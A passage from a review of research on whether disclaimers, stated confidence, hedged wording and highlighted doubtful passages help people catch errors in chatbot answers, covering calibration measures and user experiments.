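Rating a statement's truth is a different task from using advice. Nahar and colleagues asked about accuracy after every answer, so all their participants were already looking for errors, and the warning supported that. The medical students, like most chatbot users, had a task to finish, so the rating experiment is weak evidence of how much a warning would help in daily use.

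The difference in tasks cannot explain everything, though, since the disclaimer helped people use advice on the LSAT questions. Another explanation is that a warning prompts people to look for errors but doesn't help them find any. A careful reader can find a flaw in a logical argument by rereading it, but nobody can count the hidden beans in a photograph, and few people know enough economics to refute an article on taxation. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their participants lacked the knowledge to answer the article's arguments. Nahar and colleagues varied how easy the errors were to find, and their warning raised recognition by 9 percentage points for blatant inventions and 6 for subtle ones. That difference is small, but it is consistent with this explanation, which also fits the overall results better than the idea that warnings either work or fail in general.

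Lay readers also differ from trainees. Bo and colleagues' participants answered only 36% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own, so they had good reason to consider advice. Those in the control group followed more than half of even the bad advice. The medical students knew their subject and mostly kept to their own diagnosis. But medical training does not always protect people from bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones. The error-free suggestions may have raised scores, which would explain part of the gap, but the trial is a reason not to assume that all clinicians are as sceptical as the students.

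*But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, found that disclaimers had a modest effect on people's willingness to seek a second opinion, and that the effect depended heavily on the scenario. An average across many scenarios can therefore hide where a warning helps and where it does nothing.

### Telling people where a system fails

A targeted warning could help by directing people's attention to the answers that need it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea on systems that classify text and images, not on chatbots. The study divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the same answers with warnings on ten of the 30 items. A warning might say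 that the model was only 20% accurate for this type of item. The researchers had written the AI's answers in advance and told participants that the system was 90% accurate, although only 73% of the answers were right.

People who saw the warnings were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. More importantly, their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task from that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

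The warnings clearly helped people correct errors in one case, which involved two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. Participants could tell the birds apart once they had a reason to look.

Precise warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the hotel reviews. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, participants could have been right about 80% of them by choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI. A chatbot's warning might therefore work better if it included an instruction, such as "References are often invented, so look this one up before you cite it", because an error rate alone leaves readers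 to work out what to do.

Warnings on some answers could also affect how people treat the rest. Cabrera and colleagues believe that their participants relied more on the AI where no warning appeared, though the difference from people who never saw warnings was not significant. This reliance would have helped in their experiment, where the AI was right on 95% of the unmarked items, but it would be dangerous with a chatbot that often fails without a warning. A company that uses targeted warnings should therefore measure how often the unmarked answers are wrong, as well as the marked ones.

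Participants who saw the warnings in the review and bird tasks became more accurate over the 30 items. This suggests that people can learn to use specific warnings, at least during a task of about 15 minutes. None of the chatbot experiments above compared a general warning with a targeted one, so there is no good estimate of how much a company would gain by replacing one with the other.

### Whether people stop noticing notices

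Designers often claim that users stop seeing a permanent notice, as Nielsen Norman Group does when it compares chatbot notices to California's chemical labels. The closest evidence comes from computer security. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell significantly as people saw security warnings repeatedly. Other research found that attention recovered after a period without the warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance countered the loss. Chatbot notices probably lose attention in a similar way, but these experiments did not test them.

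Direct evidence about AI notices is much weaker. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs of "banner blindness" in a survey of 52 people, who read short passages with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For passages about AI, the average was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. People apparently reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer they had not seen, so the ratings are a poor measure of attention. Todkar also did not compare people's first encounters with a notice to later ones, which a test of repetition would require.

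People can overlook a notice even the first time they see it. In the German experiment, 55% of participants wrongly answered a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them did not make the disclaimer's effect significant, so inattention was probably not the only reason it made so little difference.

Bo and colleagues raise a separate problem, alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that turn out to be unfounded. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and displays the same notice with every answer, 19 out of 20 notices accompany a correct answer. Changing the colour or wording might make people look at the notice again, but they would soon learn that it still appears whether or not the answer is correct. Showing it only where errors are more likely, as Nielsen Norman Group proposes, would reduce the repetition and the false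 alarms.

Most of the experiments in this section could not detect such changes because they lasted only minutes. Participants typically took about 16 minutes in the rating experiment and 10 in the LSAT and jar experiment. Some of the medical students may have seen ChatGPT's notice so often before the trial that they had already learned to ignore it. Researchers would have to follow new users for weeks to test whether the notice affects their decisions less over time.

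### What the 2026 review concludes

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. They consider targeted cues promising but little tested. They expect people to rely less on hallucinations when an interface shows which content is riskier and makes checking feasible than when it only reminds them that errors are possible.

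The evidence is mixed, but the review somewhat underrates general warnings and overrates targeted ones. It omits Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the most favourable to a general warning. It also states that Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains, although they raised overall accuracy in only two, and only compared with people who had no AI. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the general disclaimer did better than highlighting, which is more specific.

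The review's complaint about measurement is harder to dispute. Researchers often infer from a change in people's final decisions that they became sceptical or checked the answer. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI and classify all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. None of the studies varied the kind of content to test whether people are more careful with, say, medical guidance or citations than with other answers.

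The medical students' result has several possible explanations. They might not have noticed the warning, or they might have noticed it but already doubted ChatGPT as much as it was meant to make them. They might also have become more doubtful but had no way to check the advice. All three would produce the same rate of changed diagnoses, but only the first calls for a more visible warning. In the second case, the students need no further warning, and in the third they need a source to check the advice against.

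## Experiments on stated confidence

A chatbot's stated confidence can change from answer to answer, unlike a standing notice, so it could help people doubt the answers that are more likely to be wrong. This works only if the signal behind the words or numbers is related to whether the answer is right, and if people respond to it sensibly.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability before it picks one, and developers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave two models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one. If C had a probability of 0.46 and the other letters had less, the model's answer was C and its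 confidence was 0.46. For questions without listed options, they had a third model give a short answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence score.

Such a score measures how likely the model is to produce one continuation rather than the alternatives. The probability of a whole sentence is harder to interpret, because a model may divide probability among several wordings of the same fact. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that this probability may not match what users mean by uncertainty, and that the chance that the answer is correct might be more useful.

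Developers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A model that makes up a little-known person's birthday will probably give a different date each time, so its agreement score will be low. This method works without access to the model's internal numbers, but each repetition takes time and costs money. It measures how stable the answers are, so it misses any falsehood the model repeats consistently.

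The easiest method, available to anyone in an ordinary chat, is to ask the model how sure it is. But the model writes "85%" the way it writes everything else, by predicting a likely continuation, so the figure need not match the token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence that such scores imitate how people express certainty in the training text and do not reflect the model's real uncertainty.

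The problem is clearest in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with three to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Yet their internal states contain information about which answers are likely to be wrong. The paper therefore treats the invented percentage as a "readout failure", meaning that this information isn't reflected in the confidence they report. Results for larger models are mixed. Some researchers have used carefully written prompts to get fairly well-calibrated percentages for short answers, but overconfidence remains common.

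### Calibration is not enough

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With n answers in a group and N in total, the formula is:

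Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a system marks 60 answers as 90% certain and 40 answers as 60% certain.

| Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 72% | | 0.06 |

The calibration error is 0.06. Suppose the system instead marks all 100 answers as 72% certain. Since 72 of them are right, the calibration error falls to zero, but the marks no longer help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. With the original marks, someone with time to check 40 answers could choose the ones marked 60% and find 16 wrong answers. With the same mark on every answer, they would have to choose 40 at random and would find about 11 on average.

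The missing quality is discrimination, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Discrimination is 0.62 for the two labels in the example and 0.5 for the single label. A company could remove the calibration error by changing "90%" to "80%", but discrimination would stay at 0.62 because the same answers would still have the higher label.

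A low calibration error is therefore poor evidence that a confidence label is useful. It also doesn't show the direction of the error, so an overconfident system and an underconfident one can have the same score. Yona and colleagues want researchers who try to reduce hallucination to plot how many right answers a system must give up to reach each error rate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures miss whole classes of failure. For example, when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. No single answer is wrong, so the fault appears only when the question is repeated.

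### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence label, so users have to judge them by their wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this. In their first experiment, 122 US adults each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so only 50% to 63% of the answers in each set were right.

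On the multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had a discrimination of only 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information that readers did not get from the models' explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the answers.

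In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers instructed the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. Both the wording and the length strongly affected people's confidence in the answer. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them identify errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

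A fuller explanation can also give readers bad reasons to doubt an answer, which is a warning for designers who hope it will let readers judge for themselves. For example, the model correctly chose velocity when asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The instruction to sound unsure then led it to write that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together.

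Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when people had read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence score was low. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant had a session in which the wording consistently matched the model's confidence, although UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the experiment as if the two had been linked from the start. People might have responded more strongly if they had learned to rely on the hedges.

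In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own choices more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

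### Hedges and decisions

Kim and colleagues asked 404 US participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources. Half the answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

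| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Right answers | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased the share of right answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Nielsen Norman Group based its advice to write "I'm not completely sure" instead of "It's not clear" on this research.

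However, the evidence for preferring first-person hedges is weaker than it looks, because the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged answers, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 73% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest effect of first-person hedges was that people wanted to use the system less.

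The hedges improved accuracy even though the researchers had placed them at random, which meant a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Rejecting more answers at random would not have helped, because half of them were right. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers. Checking probably explains much of this, since people in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

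People in the first-person group also did better on questions where the AI didn't hedge. They were right on 76% of the questions where it hedged and 74% of those where it didn't, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. The hedges may therefore have worked partly as a general warning, which was hard to overlook because it was the first thing people read. That would be a benefit of hedged wording, but it wouldn't show that people can use it to tell which answers are wrong.

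The group without AI was as accurate as the first-person group and faster than people who saw AI answers without hedges, mainly because the AI was so often wrong. If the AI were more accurate, people would find fewer errors through the extra searching.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested hedges that did carry information. Participants played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI assistant, and chose whether to accept each answer or look it up later. In a first test, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply. They accepted nearly 90% of replies that began with an expression of certainty and looked up about 90% of those that began with a hedge. They accepted replies that began with a plain statement, such as "The answer is", as often as those that began with an expression of certainty.

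People therefore treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. This supports the definitions of hallucination that count any unqualified falsehood as a confident error, even if the model never writes "certainly". It also means a company can't avoid conveying confidence by leaving any mention of it out of a chatbot's answers.

In the next tests, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Accepting a right answer earned a point, accepting a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Half of the answers were wrong.

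- **Reliable wording.** Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time.
- **Confident errors.** Five wrong answers early in the game sounded certain. Participants made the right decision in 76% of the rounds during this period and 86% later, although the wording had become fully reliable.
- **Hedged right answers.** Five right answers early in the game came with a hedge. Participants made the right decision in 66% of the rounds during this period, but in 98% later.

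Confident errors seem to have done more lasting damage than needless hedges. The groups were small, though, and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which may have inflated the scores. The reliable wording also had perfect discrimination, which is unrealistic, since the confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic questions. The game shows that people can learn to use hedges when the hedges are reliable.

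### A large test of labels, percentages and sources

Warren and colleagues compared several factuality indicators in a much larger experiment in June 2025. It involved 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each looked at one smartphone screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The researchers randomly varied what accompanied the answer:

- no indicator
- a small label reading "high" or "low" confidence, with a "Learn more" link
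- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence of 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording, such as a remark that plant experts agree or that not many sources list the same instructions

They also varied the topic and whether the answer was right. The questions were about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, and the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave a starting dose five times too high.

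Participants first rated the answer's accuracy, how much information they had for judging it, their trust in the chatbot's responses and their overall impression, all from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust and impression again.

| Before the correct answer was known | Higher average accuracy rating | Lower average accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | 3.78 (right) | 3.63 (wrong) |
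| High and low confidence, where shown | 3.77 (high) | 3.62 (low) |
| Source icons and confidence bubble | 3.79 (sources) | 3.66 (bubble) |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the plant advice and school physics were easy to check. Whether the confidence indicator was high or low affected their ratings of an answer's accuracy about as much as whether the answer was correct. High and low indicators each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so they were as likely to mislead people as to help them.

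The type of indicator explained only about 0.2% of the variation in accuracy ratings, and no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Small labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages did, which is a little surprising because most of the people Warren and colleagues had interviewed preferred percentages. Source icons combined with confident or doubtful wording gave people the strongest sense that they had enough information to judge the answer, but this combination scored only 0.16 points higher than the bubble.

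These comparisons understate the effect a confidence indicator can have, because the average for each type of indicator includes both people who saw high confidence and people who saw low confidence. If "85%" raises a rating and "30%" lowers it, the average for percentages may stay close to the average for no indicator. Comparing high with low confidence avoids this problem, but that difference is also small, at 0.15 points.

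Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or on their impression of the chatbot. Correctness now had a very large effect, with trust rising by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and falling by 1.42 after a wrong one. Indicators could still be useful in practice, because a confidence label helps mainly before people know whether an answer is right, and outside an experiment they may never find out.

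Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, though this effect was tiny as well. They conclude that designers should prefer cautious indicators, which fits the lasting effect of confident errors in the trivia game. But high confidence had also tended to raise people's first ratings, so their trust had further to fall, and the larger drop does not necessarily mean that they ended up trusting the chatbot less than the others did.

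Participants were more sceptical of medical answers, whatever indicator they saw. The researchers believe the indicators had less influence for these answers, but the effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics. The medical screenshots also ended by advising people to consult a healthcare professional, so even the version without an indicator contained a kind of warning.

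The main limitation is that participants judged screenshots of other people's questions. They had no personal stake in the answers, and they could not click on a source or ask a follow-up question. Each participant rated only one answer, so they could not learn whether the indicator was reliable. The experiment is good evidence about first impressions in a large and varied group, but it did not measure whether people would rely on the answers. Someone whose rating falls by 0.15 points might still follow the advice, or might check it.

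### What companies ask of their models

Everyone who reads a chatbot's answer sees how it is worded, including people who would never look at a label. OpenAI therefore covers wording in the Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the rule, it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be incorrect. In its constitution for Claude, a statement of the company's aims used in training, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence.

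Such principles are hard to apply because almost any factual answer could be wrong. A model needs a threshold for when to hedge, and the right one depends on the use. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a chatbot for entertainment could express certainty more freely than one for critical work.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how often models express certainty or doubt, using 284 multiple-choice questions and nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families between June and November 2023. Without special instructions, only 5% of answers expressed either. More did when prompts asked the models to state their certainty or explain their reasoning, but across all of these prompts, expressions of certainty (20% of answers) were more common than hedges (14%).

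The wording carried some information. Answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. But a phrase like "I'm confident" is a poor description of an answer with a 47% chance of being wrong. These models are long out of date, and their error rate is weak evidence about current ones, but models have continued to express too little doubt. In the 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's models seldom hedged when they were wrong, despite the company's rule.

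Training may be part of the cause. After a model has learned to predict text, companies often have people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers that it scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested an openly available reward model on answers that began in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. The raters showed no preference for emphatic certainty, but a model can learn from their dislike of doubt to leave it out.

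Another possible cause, according to Steyvers and colleagues, is that a model continues with text that fits the answer it has already written, so its explanation may sound more certain than the original choice was. If so, asking for an explanation after the answer would tend to hide the model's uncertainty.

### Whether models' words match their confidence

Yona and colleagues' standard of faithful uncertainty requires a model's words to match its internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measures this for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For each step of the reasoning, another language model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimated the reasoning model's internal confidence on the same scale. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between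 the two numbers, so a step with decisive wording (0.9) and middling confidence (0.5) scores 0.6.

They averaged these scores so that each level of confidence counted. On the standard version of the scale, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence and 1 if the two match perfectly. The two models that Gani and colleagues studied in most detail averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on how they estimated confidence.

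These models' wording stayed fairly decisive even when their answers were nearly always wrong. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 63% of a set of mathematics competition problems but only 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. The average decisiveness of its wording fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.68.

More hesitant wording was not always more faithful. Gani and colleagues compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after training on long examples of reasoning. The figures below are for graduate-level science questions.

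| | Ordinary version | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Internal confidence | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The trained version questioned and corrected itself more often, but by this measure its internal confidence had risen slightly. It had learned to sound cautious, so a reader would have been wrong to mistake its hesitation for real doubt. A company that judged its models by counting hedges would have recorded an improvement. Prompts that asked the models to express their uncertainty faithfully barely changed the scores, although similar prompts had helped models that do not reason before answering.

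The results also depend heavily on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on agreement among repeated attempts. A claim that a chatbot's words match its confidence therefore means little unless the company explains which measure it used.

Yona and colleagues are more optimistic about reasoning models, citing two 2025 studies in which these models expressed their confidence better than other models did. The results may differ because the studies scored different things. Gani and colleagues rated the wording of the reasoning as well as the final answer, and a model might hesitate while reasoning but state its conclusion with appropriate confidence. They also tested openly available models that are now well behind the best commercial ones. Their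 results are a good reason to test a chatbot's hedges before relying on them, but they don't show how faithful the hedges in ChatGPT or Claude are today.

### Whether hedging makes answers less useful

Some experimental evidence supports the objection that hedges make answers less useful. The raters in the training data disliked hedges, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a system that kept writing "I'm not sure". Needless hedges also create extra work. Early in the trivia game, when Marvin hedged on correct answers, people looked up answers they could have accepted.

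Yona and colleagues reply that hedging lets a model share uncertain answers it would otherwise have to withhold. A doctor can be trusted without knowing everything, but has to make clear which diagnoses are certain and which are only possible. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models state answers plainly when they are confident and hedge without being asked when they aren't.

The strength of this reply depends on discrimination. In the earlier example of 100 answers, suppose the system hedges only on the 40 answers marked 60%, and the reader checks each of them. The reader finds 16 errors, or one for every 2.5 checks. If the system hedges on all 100 and the reader checks them all, the rate is one for every 3.6. Hedging selectively saves effort, but it leaves 12 errors among the 60 answers that sound certain, which people tend to accept. With better discrimination, the system could leave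 fewer errors unmarked without hedging more often.

People's dislike of hedges is also an unreliable guide for product decisions. The search engine in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong half the time, so it was reasonable to want to use it less. If a company had tested the two kinds of hedge only by asking people whether they would use the product again, it would have rejected the first-person version, the only one that made people significantly more accurate.

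## Experiments on marking doubtful passages

A hedge at the start of an answer casts doubt on all of it, even if only one date is wrong. Marks within the text can be more precise. If the mark is in the right place, a reader who sees a single date in red knows what to look up and may not need to check the rest.

### How marking works

After the model writes its answer, software splits the text into words, phrases or separate claims. For example, "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" contains at least three claims: he studied architecture, he later moved to Paris, and he moved in 1950. The software then scores each piece using token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers or comparison with a source. Designers choose a threshold, and the interface colours, annotates or removes whatever scores below it.

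Marks share the weaknesses of the score behind them, so those based on repeated answers miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Several research prototypes use these methods. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RELIC, which compares several long answers to the same question and uses their consistency to help people assess each claim. Another, HILL, flags likely hallucinations. Mei and colleagues argue that showing doubtful passages is not enough, because people still have to decide which ones to check and how. Their system, also called U-Lens, therefore ranks the passages and suggests what to do about each.

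### Product search

Marking doubtful passages has changed people's decisions most clearly in product search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery service. The better car had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 US participants used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. Those using the GPT-3.5 tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and did about as well on four routine pairs.

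The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong, giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people using the language model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, and users of the two tools rated their results as equally reliable.

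In the second experiment, all 120 participants used a language model. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw each measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks. On the pair that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of those who saw no marks chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

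The marks worked largely by prompting people to check. The table covers participants who had asked for the whole comparison in a single question.

| Asked a meaningful follow-up question | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without marks | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| With marks | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People with marks checked somewhat more after right answers, but much more after wrong ones.

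However, the researchers had arranged favourable conditions by supplying the model with correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair. Red was therefore a good sign of an error, and asking again would give the right figure. In a real product, the model might repeat its mistake. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people in the groups with marks chose the wrong car.

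### Code

A low probability is a less reliable sign of error in computer code than in a fact such as a car's cargo space, which has one correct value. A programmer could give a variable many suitable names, so even a good name may have a low probability.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared marks based on probability with marks that showed what programmers were likely to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three short pieces of AI-written code, one without marks and one with each kind. To predict likely changes, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code, and marked any token that at least four out of six had changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods marked about the same amount of text.

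In one task, the code wrongly added a "0" to every result. The marks based on earlier edits highlighted exactly that "0", while the low-probability marks fell on correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

| | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Tokens likely to be edited marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
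| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens that programmers changed | | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the marks (1–7) | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Marking low-probability tokens gave programmers no benefit over unmarked code. When the marks were instead on tokens likely to be edited, programmers worked significantly faster than with low-probability marks and added significantly less code than with no marks. They were also faster than with unmarked code, but that difference was only marginally significant. The share of tests passed did not differ significantly among the three versions.

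These marks were also close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already solved the same problems. A company would have to predict how people will edit code that nobody has corrected yet, perhaps from records of its users' past edits.

Together, the two studies suggest that designers who rely on token probabilities should mark details such as figures and dates before general wording. Bo and colleagues coloured low-probability words throughout the text, and their highlighting reduced the use of good advice as well as bad.

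### Which style people prefer

How accurately the marks identify doubtful passages matters more than their colour, but a poor style can make even accurate marks hard to use. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested six styles in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source passage that they were to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was about Beyoncé's films and roughly half of the answer was wrong. The second used a medical question and one about human resources.

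Participants first rated the plain answer, then the same answer with marks. One style coloured all of the text on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the doubtful parts, and a third added numerical scores. Each style had two versions, one marking whole phrases and the other marking single terms. The ratings below run from 1 to 7.

| Style | Ease of checking, experiment 1 | Ease of checking, experiment 2 | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 |
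|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 4.29 | 4.81 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| All phrases coloured | 4.74 | 5.03 | 3.31 | 3.67 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.22 | 3.38 |
| Phrases with scores | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.21 | 3.55 |
| All terms coloured | 4.72 | 4.23 | 3.62 | 3.34 |
| Doubtful terms coloured | 4.88 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| Terms with scores | 4.32 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2.94 |

Participants most liked the version with all phrases coloured, but the evidence that it made checking easier is weak. In the first experiment they rated it easier to check than the plain answer (p = 0.03), but no difference in ease remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the second, the difference was not significant even before correction. Marks on single terms did worse in the second experiment, perhaps because each answer had 17 or 39 of them instead of ten. Participants found an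 answer with a score on every term significantly harder to check than one with no marks.

These results are opinions about checking. The researchers did not measure how many errors people found. The scores were also more dependable than a product's would be. The researchers wrote them by hand in the first experiment. In the second, software produced them by comparing the altered answer with a correct original, which a real chatbot would not have.

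Nearly every marking style raised trust, although the answer contained the same number of errors. That is reasonable if people were rating the whole system, since marking errors makes it more useful. Do and colleagues also report that marks lowered trust among people who initially thought the answer accurate and raised it among the rest, which they interpret as better calibration. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second initially thought the answer accurate. People who start with unusually high ratings also tend to give lower ones the next time, whatever they see in between.

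### Long answers

A long answer may contain more doubtful passages than anyone has time to check. Before building U-Lens, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in three long answers. Participants were often suspicious of exact dates, numbers and names, whereas Illingworth had remarked that an exact figure makes a sentence feel checked. They may have reacted differently because they had been told to look for doubtful content. They also doubted statements that didn't seem to fit together. For example, one text reported an observation in 1054, then gave 1968 as the date of the first detection.

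U-Lens marks words, sentences, longer passages and apparent contradictions of this kind. A list beside the answer puts the most doubtful items first, and each item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it, such as a web search. For everything except contradictions, the priority score is one minus the system's estimate of the probability that the item is supported. The researchers fitted this estimate to 7,059 items that another language model had checked with web search.

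Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each had to correct two answers for a teammate and could make only five checks per answer. They used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler interface for the other, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

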